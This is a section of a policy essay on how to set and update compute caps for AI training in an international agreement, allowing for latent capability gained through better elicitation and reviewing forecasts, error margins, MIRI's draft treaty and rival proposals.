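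These results measure a ceiling for one method of scaffold design, which is not necessarily a ceiling for the model. On one HotpotQA question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original scaffold never retrieved the passage with the answer in 128 attempts. A new scaffold searched for the right name, found the passage 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. An analyst who had seen only the original results might have concluded that the question was beyond the model. A ceiling based on failed attempts is therefore a forecast and can be wrong.

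The ceiling could also depend on model size. *Beyond the Model* (2026) compared elaborate scaffolds with a minimal one on SWE-bench Verified and found that the gains from the elaborate scaffolds generally shrank as models became stronger. If hazardous skills follow the same pattern, a growth rate measured on the best models will be too low for the smaller models near a cap. The GPT-2 argument suggests that very small models have little to gain on hard tasks, so mid-sized models may gain the most.

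### A forecast of benchmark scores, and the outcome

Forecasting scores directly avoids the problems of compute-equivalent gain, and the forecasts can be checked against later data. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) used backtesting to compare six methods of forecasting scores. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions against newer ones, using 38 models from a public leaderboard.

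They chose a method with two steps. The first fits a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models over time. An Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, here reflects how often people prefer one model's answers to another's. The second step fits an S-shaped curve that converts an Elo rating into a benchmark score:

Elo = a + b × date

score = 1/(1 + e^(−(c + k × Elo))).

A forecaster uses the date of interest to predict a rating, then uses the rating to predict a score. Pimpale and colleagues could also have predicted scores from training compute within a single model family, but they expected this to underestimate scores because it omits algorithmic improvements between families.

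"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that, by the beginning of 2026, general-purpose agents with little tuning for the test (low elicitation) would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. The method did not account for then-recent advances in using inference compute, so the forecasts might be too conservative.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives 80.9% as the best reported score at the end of 2025, so the forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high. The forecast for low elicitation was about 22 points too low. With one minimal scaffold, Vals AI recorded 76.4% for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025. The benchmark's developers measured 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, as Willison (2026) reports in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

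The gap between the two kinds of agent matters most for latent capability. The forecasts implied that good elicitation would add 33 points at the start of 2026, but the actual gap was about 4. For Claude Opus 4.5, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* likewise reports a gap of only 0.8 points between a minimal scaffold and a much more elaborate one. Developers had probably trained their newer models to do much of what a good scaffold used to do. The comparison isn't exact, because the minimal scaffold of 2026 may be better than the ones Pimpale and colleagues had in mind.

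With other benchmarks included, the forecast errors were not all in the same direction. Epoch AI's article covers two more of the benchmarks in the forecast, along with the median prediction from a survey of 421 people.

| Benchmark | Forecast by Pimpale and colleagues | Median survey forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: software bugs | 54% with low elicitation, 87% for the best agents | 88% | 80.9% |
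| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 55% with low elicitation, 66% for the best agents | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research, where 1 matches the human baseline | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

For a hazard such as network intrusion, Cybench is the most relevant of the three, and both forecasts were far too low. Some survey respondents thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores on a cybersecurity test. An error of 16 points in one year is large for a cap, and corresponds to a factor of about 8 in training compute on the invented release line.

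Forecasters more often overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the group predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may have held scores down. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and finds serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those flawed problems number about 82 of the benchmark's 500, which makes scores above 84% difficult to reach legitimately.

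Scores still went well above that. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with the minimal scaffold, according to Vals AI, so it must have passed most of the problems that OpenAI considered flawed. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. Forecasts of scores on this benchmark therefore depend partly on how much of it ends up in training data.

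### From new models to a fixed model

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not bound an old model's gains, because it predicts the highest score among all models available at a future date, most of which do not exist yet. Lifland and colleagues distinguish three trends, and this forecast follows the one for new models with new methods. Bounding an old model's gains requires forecasting the trend for old models with new methods.

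The frontier forecast is usually an upper limit on the scores of older models, because they are unlikely to overtake the best new ones, but this limit is rarely helpful. In the invented example, C already scores 56%, so any forecast for the best model in 2028 will be above the danger score of 50%. The government cannot use that forecast to determine whether a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will have passed 50% by then, because it contains no information about training compute.

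The separate forecasts for low elicitation and for the best agents do not solve this problem either. The gap between them measures the difference between ways of using the models available at one time, not how the performance of any one of those models changes over the following two years.

A suitable experiment would keep the models fixed and vary the methods. Testers could take four open-weight models with different amounts of training compute and collect the best enhancement of each of the five types for each year since 2023. Testing every on/off combination of five enhancements takes 32 runs per model, or 128 runs across the four models for each year's methods. Lifland and colleagues recommend experiments of this sort and note that the code for many enhancements is free, though they expect practical difficulties.

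The results would give measured values for overlap in place of the guesses. Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points on its own, fine-tuning adds 8, and the two together add 13. Fine-tuning adds only 3 of its 8 points once the scaffold is in place, so its gain should be raised to the power 3/8, or about 0.4. Repeating the runs with each year's methods at the same inference budget would give g, and a steady decline in the yearly gains would be evidence of a ceiling.

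A retest can isolate the effect of a new scaffold only if nothing else changes. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the scaffold for its *SWE-bench Verified* tests and retested important models, whose scores rose significantly. This is the right kind of retest, but Epoch AI also changed the software environment and the token limits, so the rise can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

Testers could use the same data to backtest the forecast bound. They would estimate g from the methods available up to 2025, predict how the old models would score with 2026 methods, and compare the prediction with the actual scores. Growth may well be uneven. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits of dozens of successive scaffold releases on a fixed model, in which performance often stalled or got worse on earlier tasks. After several such backtests, the analyst could base the high percentile for g on the size of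 past errors instead of a guess.

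## Combining the corrections to set a compute cap

A law or treaty needs one number for its cap, but the corrections produce several. The table gives the results for the invented network-intrusion hazard. The discounts of 5 to 30 are values an analyst might choose based on published gains if nobody had retested the models.

| Method | Threshold (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| No correction: smallest model to pass at release | 10^26 |
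| Spacing correction: straight line through the release scores | 4.6×10^25 |
| Spacing correction, then a discount of 5 to 30 | 9.3×10^24 to 1.5×10^24 |
| Envelope of December 2026 scores, with a line between A and B | 7.3×10^24 |
| Forecast for December 2028, growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year | 4.6×10^23 |
| Forecast for December 2028, growth of 1 | 7.3×10^22 |
| Forecast for December 2028, growth of 1.6 | 4.6×10^21 |

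The envelope figure falls inside the discount range because the December methods reduced the compute needed to reach the danger score by a factor of 6.4. A discount of 5 would have put the threshold about 27% too high, and a discount of 30 would have put it too low by a factor of nearly five.

### Data, errors and manipulation

The spacing correction needs scores and compute figures for models on both sides of the danger score. It can err in either direction, but the result stays between B and C whichever curve is used, so choosing a favorable curve gives an interested party little room to manipulate it. A developer who wants a high threshold would do better to keep a mid-sized model's scores private, so that the gap between B and C stays wide.

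A discount needs the least data, only a dated threshold and a published gain. The resulting cap is too high if later methods beat those in the published studies, and too low if the first testers had already used the published methods. Published gains range from 1 to more than a million, so each side in a negotiation can find a study that supports its position. Once the parties agree on a factor, though, nobody can change it by interfering with a test.

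The envelope requires access to the old models, secret tasks and a lot of testers' time. The cap it gives is usually too high, because testers never find the best method for every model. Rerunning the winning method on new tasks easily exposes a falsely high score, but a half-hearted search for methods is much harder to prove. A company that wants a looser cap can also withdraw its old models. To reduce both problems, rival countries could test the same open-weight models separately and keep the higher score, which would give the country that wants the lower cap a reason to search hard.

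Forecasts are the easiest to manipulate, because no test can refute them until the forecast date arrives. A negotiator who argues for a growth rate of 0.6 instead of 1.6 raises the 2028 threshold a hundredfold, and the existing data can support either rate. The parties could limit this manipulation by agreeing on how to calculate the growth rate before anyone sees the latest retests.

### Counting a gain twice

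Using several corrections together can count the same gain more than once. Suppose that, to be safe, the analyst divides the envelope figure of 7.3×10^24 FLOP by B's gain of 6.8 and gets 1.1×10^24. The envelope figure already includes everything the December methods added to B. On the December line, a model trained with 1.1×10^24 FLOP would score about 32%, 18 points short of the danger score.

A forecast can also double-count a gain if it starts from the wrong date. It should start from the last test, in December 2026. If the analyst instead starts from B's release 19 months earlier, a growth rate of 0.6 lowers the threshold by a further factor of 9, for progress that the retest already measured.

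Better training recipes can also be counted twice, though less obviously. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The estimate of 3 concerns pre-training, so an analyst can add a forecast of elicitation gains to it with little overlap. The estimate of 60 comes from comparing finished models, whose scores already reflect better post-training, so adding a full elicitation forecast to it would count many of the same improvements twice.

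### An order of work

An analyst can avoid most double counting by working in this order:

1. Correct for spacing by fitting a curve through the scores.
2. Retest every model that is still available, and fit the curve again with the new scores.
3. Apply a discount only to models that nobody can retest.
4. Forecast only the gains that people will make after the last test.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a company trained a model E with 5×10^24 FLOP, recorded a score of 33% and then withdrew it. The analyst can roughly estimate E's December score by multiplying its compute by the gain from the December methods and reading the release line at the result. A gain of 6.8 gives 48%, and a gain of 30 gives 59%. E would have passed with a gain above 9.3. The retests of A and B gave gains of 4.1 and 6.8, so E probably would not have passed, and the analyst can leave the threshold at 7.3×10^24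 with a note that E might lower it.

### Choosing a cap for a given chance of error

The cap has to sit below the threshold by some margin, and the margin depends on how large a risk the government will accept. Errors in a threshold multiply, so it is easiest to work with logarithms. Let μ be the logarithm (base 10) of the central forecast and σ its standard deviation in orders of magnitude. Then

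cap = 10^(μ − zσ),

where z is 0 for a 50% chance that the cap is too high, 1.28 for 10%, 1.64 for 5% and 2.33 for 1%. "Too high" means that someone could get a model trained just under the cap to reach the danger score before the next review.

For the invented hazard, the errors might be as follows. The first comes from the 5-point standard error on a 100-question test. The second and third are assumptions, and the last is the standard deviation of 0.3 a year that the analyst assigned to elicitation growth.

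| Source of error | Standard deviation, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Luck in A's and B's December scores | 0.2 |
| Estimates of training compute | 0.2 |
| Shape of the curve between A and B | 0.2 |
| Growth in elicitation over two years | 0.6 |

If the errors are independent, their squares add:

σ = √(0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.69.

With median growth of 0.6 a year, μ is 24.86 − 1.2 = 23.66. For a review after one year, μ is 24.26 and σ is 0.46.

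| Chance that the cap is too high | Cap with a review after one year (FLOP) | Cap with a review after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8×10^24 | 4.6×10^23 |
| 10% | 4.7×10^23 | 6.0×10^22 |
| 5% | 3.2×10^23 | 3.3×10^22 |
| 1% | 1.6×10^23 | 1.1×10^22 |

Better measurement of today's threshold would hardly change the two-year cap. Removing the first three errors completely would raise the 10% figure only from 6.0×10^22 to 7.8×10^22. Reviewing the cap every year helps far more. The government can then set the first year's cap more than five times higher, even if it accepts only a 5% risk each year to keep the two-year risk to at most about 10%.

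Negotiators should agree on an acceptable chance of error before anyone calculates the cap. Otherwise each side can start from the cap it wants and work back to the chance of error that produces it.

These caps account for better elicitation but not for better recipes. If recipes also cut the compute needed threefold a year, the two-year cap with a 10% risk has to fall by a further factor of 9, to 6.6×10^21 FLOP. That is about the training compute of the small open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. A cap that has to keep falling to offset unrestricted progress soon bans almost all training of language models, so some proposals also include measures to slow that progress.

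### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has published a draft treaty that does both. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft contains three limits on training compute:

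- a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on further training above 10^23 FLOP for models that existed before the agreement;
- approval and monitoring of any run above 10^22 FLOP, with American and Chinese inspectors present.

Scher and colleagues call the numbers in the draft their best guesses. They chose a cap of 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, and it leaves some breathing room and a buffer against algorithmic progress. The cap is about a third of the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art.

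The limit of 10^23 FLOP deals with models that are already public. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released the weights of many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using these models, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The lowest limit, 10^22 FLOP, is about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform in a week. Those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. Models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

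None of these reasons is based on a dated threshold. Scher and colleagues began with models that seemed safe and set the limit a little below them, whereas the corrections begin with a model that has passed a test for dangerous capability and work down. Their draft therefore has no gap between models to correct, and it includes no retest, discount or numerical forecast. Any allowance it makes for latent capability is part of the same buffer that must also cover better recipes.

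That buffer is a factor of 3 when measured from DeepSeek-V3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers could train a model as capable as DeepSeek-V3 within the cap after one year. If it falls 60-fold a year, they could do so after about three months. The cap would not fail then, because DeepSeek-V3 seemed safe. The rest of the margin is the unknown gap between DeepSeek-V3 and a dangerous model, which is smaller than it looks if DeepSeek-V3 has latent capability.

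For the invented hazard, the ban at 10^24 FLOP is 7.3 times below the December 2026 threshold, but this margin shrinks over time. Given the errors listed above, the chance that the ban is set too high is under 1% in December 2026, about 28% a year later and 69% by December 2028, even if recipes do not improve.

Ruiloba Portilla examined MIRI's limits and doubts that extra inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with 10^27. But the analysis does not determine how much allowance for inference a safe cap needs.

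### How the draft would slow later gains

The ban on large post-training runs would leave most low-compute elicitation legal. For model B, 10^23 FLOP is 1% of the original training compute. Based on the relative compute requirements listed in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, that is enough to teach B to use a web browser, train a checker for its answers or fine-tune it on human preferences, but not to train it on a larger model's explanations. For model C, the limit is 0.1%, which is still enough for browser training or a checker. As worded, the limit applies to each run separately, so the parties would need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse some of these runs, since anything above 10^22 FLOP needs their approval.

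Prompts and scaffolds involve no training. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes methods that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But according to its commentary on research, a ban would need to cover advances in the algorithms used for inference. Negotiators would have to decide whether writing a better scaffold counts as restricted research. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because anyone with ordinary access to a model can try new prompts.

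The restrictions on research are aimed mainly at training methods, distributed training and better AI chips. Monitored training runs could also be limited to techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. First, steady progress of threefold a year would eventually make consumer computers dangerous. Second, progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own. They worry especially about a sudden improvement in the use of inference or fine-tuning, which might come with little warning. Third, an approach other than deep learning, the method behind today's models, might succeed with so much less compute that the cap might not stop it.

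A cap alone would do little to slow research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, based on the original papers. About half would have been possible with 8 H100 chips, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 unmonitored. The estimates omit failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the total compute was higher, but researchers under a cap would also find ways to use less. The study did not cover post-training innovations, which may need even less compute.

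Effective restrictions on research would lower the growth rate in the forecast. If they halved the growth of elicitation gains from 0.6 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, the central forecast for the invented threshold in December 2028 would rise from 4.6×10^23 to 1.8×10^24 FLOP, and a cap of 10^24 would probably still hold. Nobody has tested how much such restrictions would slow elicitation, so a government should not count on this benefit until retests show it.

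### Other proposed caps

The compute thresholds in earlier treaty proposals span four orders of magnitude. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists 10^21 FLOP from Miotti and Wasil, 10^23 from Bilge, 10^24 from Trager and colleagues, and 10^25 from the campaign group PauseAI.

Part of the spread arises because the proposals apply different rules above their thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would regulate training above 10^21 FLOP but reserve it for an international institution only above 10^24. Bilge would reserve training above 10^23 for a joint laboratory and ban it everywhere above 2.5×10^25. So two proposals with thresholds a hundredfold apart can treat the same model similarly.

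More recent proposals differ widely even on where to set an outright ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists strict limits of 10^24 in MIRI's draft, 10^25 in one other proposal and 10^27 in two more. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some at the frontier.

The reasons given for these numbers seldom involve latent capability. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) justifies a ban at 10^24 FLOP by citing an old forecast of when computers would match the human brain, GPT-4's results in professional exams, and experts' predictions that human-level AI is near. It adds that the vast majority of AI development needs far less compute. These are reasons to worry about large models in general, and they would support a ban at 10^23 or 10^25 FLOP about as well.

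Miotti describes one case of latent capability, in a proposed emergency drill. Officials would imagine that a new prompting technique lets ChatGPT users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks, and would practise having OpenAI withdraw the service. The drill would help with a model that only OpenAI can run, but not with a model whose weights have been published. In Scholefield and colleagues' comparison of thresholds, no proposal includes a numerical allowance for such discoveries. The usual argument for revising a threshold is that training is becoming more efficient.

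*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) comes closest to providing an allowance. It recommends a substantial safety margin until capability tests become more precise, but does not specify how large the margin should be.

### The dispute over caution

Supporters of a low cap argue mainly that nobody can undo a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that training leaves copies on many chips and in many saved checkpoints, and that a country cannot prove to a rival that it has deleted them all. A model that took 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If such a model proved dangerous, inspectors would have to monitor the use of small clusters all over the world, which is much harder than monitoring large training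 runs.

The main drawback of a low cap is that it prevents useful models from being trained. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial capabilities. To reduce the loss, they would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions above the cap for work such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Critics also doubt that a compute cap tracks risk well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". That uncertainty widens the margin a cautious government needs, but it also makes it more likely that a given banned model would have been harmless.

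A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose each order of magnitude by which the cap is too low costs one unit, and each order of magnitude by which it is too high costs k units. The cap with the lowest expected cost is the one whose chance of being too high is

1/(1 + k).

If setting the cap too high is as bad as setting it too low, the government should accept a 50% chance that the cap is too high. If a cap that is too high is 9 times worse, it should accept a 10% chance, and if it is 99 times worse, 1%. For the invented hazard with a two-year review, these choices give caps of 4.6×10^23, 6.0×10^22 and 1.1×10^22 FLOP. People who agree on all the test results can therefore still want caps that differ by a factor of about 40. For a hazard that could kill many people, a ratio well above 9 seems reasonable, since a cap that is too low would mean losing some useful models for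 a year or two.

A low cap is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most facilities with the power of 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Detection becomes much harder below that size, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s need about ten months to reach 10^26 FLOP, while a hidden group of 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

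This is a strong objection to relying on a low cap alone, but it gives little reason to raise the cap. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is dangerous, raising the cap to 10^26 would legalize training it without making secret training any easier to detect. It would be better to keep track of more chips early. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that the amount of monitored compute has to start large or keep growing, because efficiency improves about threefold a year.

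### Ways to update the cap

The simplest rule is a fixed number. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. But unlike the energy in a kiloton, the capability that 10^24 FLOP can produce rises each year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a model trained at a fixed cap after three years would match one trained with 27 times as much compute at the start. A fixed cap therefore has to start very low or expire soon.

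An automatic formula could lower the cap without a new negotiation. In the invented example, a cap with a one-year review and a 10% risk is about 15 times below the latest measured threshold. A treaty could simply adopt that ratio:

cap = latest measured threshold / 15.

With the release scores, the rule would have set the cap at 3.1×10^24 FLOP. B's retest would then have lowered it to 4.9×10^23 FLOP. Even the first cap would have been below the December threshold, so no model trained under it would have been dangerous by December.

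Under a formula, a bad test result changes the law. A leading company could publish an inflated score for a small model to tighten the cap on its competitors, so the treaty should require confirmation on a second set of secret tasks. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level on broad tests with less compute than the previous best. That would detect better training recipes, but it would detect latent capability only if officials also retested old models with new methods. A broad test could also miss a new scaffold that helps only with network intrusion.

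A limit on a quantity other than compute would still need updates. Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki for limits based partly on pre-training loss, each of which companies would cross only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers this better than limiting compute alone, because efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration. Loss reflects better pre-training recipes, but it stays the same when someone finds a better scaffold for a finished model. A limit on loss therefore needs the same correction for latent capability as a limit on compute.

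An expert body can use evidence that no formula anticipates, such as a new kind of attack or a fault in the test. The European Commission can already change the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a full vote of Parliament. Proposals differ on how often to revisit thresholds. Miotti wants signatories to discuss changes at least once a year, while Heim and Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues quote, suggest "every couple of months". But governments and companies can pressure experts, and experts may hesitate to ban training that is already under way.

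MIRI's draft gives this work to a technical body with the power to test models trained within the limits. Its commentary says the body should also follow progress in elicitation, such as a new prompting method that makes an old model much better at an important test. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the body could change the compute limits immediately. But the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and each council member, initially the United States and China, would have a veto.

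Scher and colleagues value the veto because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also lets one country restore a cap that a retest has just shown to be too high. The draft could avoid this by keeping a reduction based on a confirmed retest in force until every council member agreed to reverse it, and by requiring unanimous approval before any increase took effect. The formula could set the size of the reduction, and the experts would check the test behind it and lower the cap further when they had evidence the formula doesn't account for.
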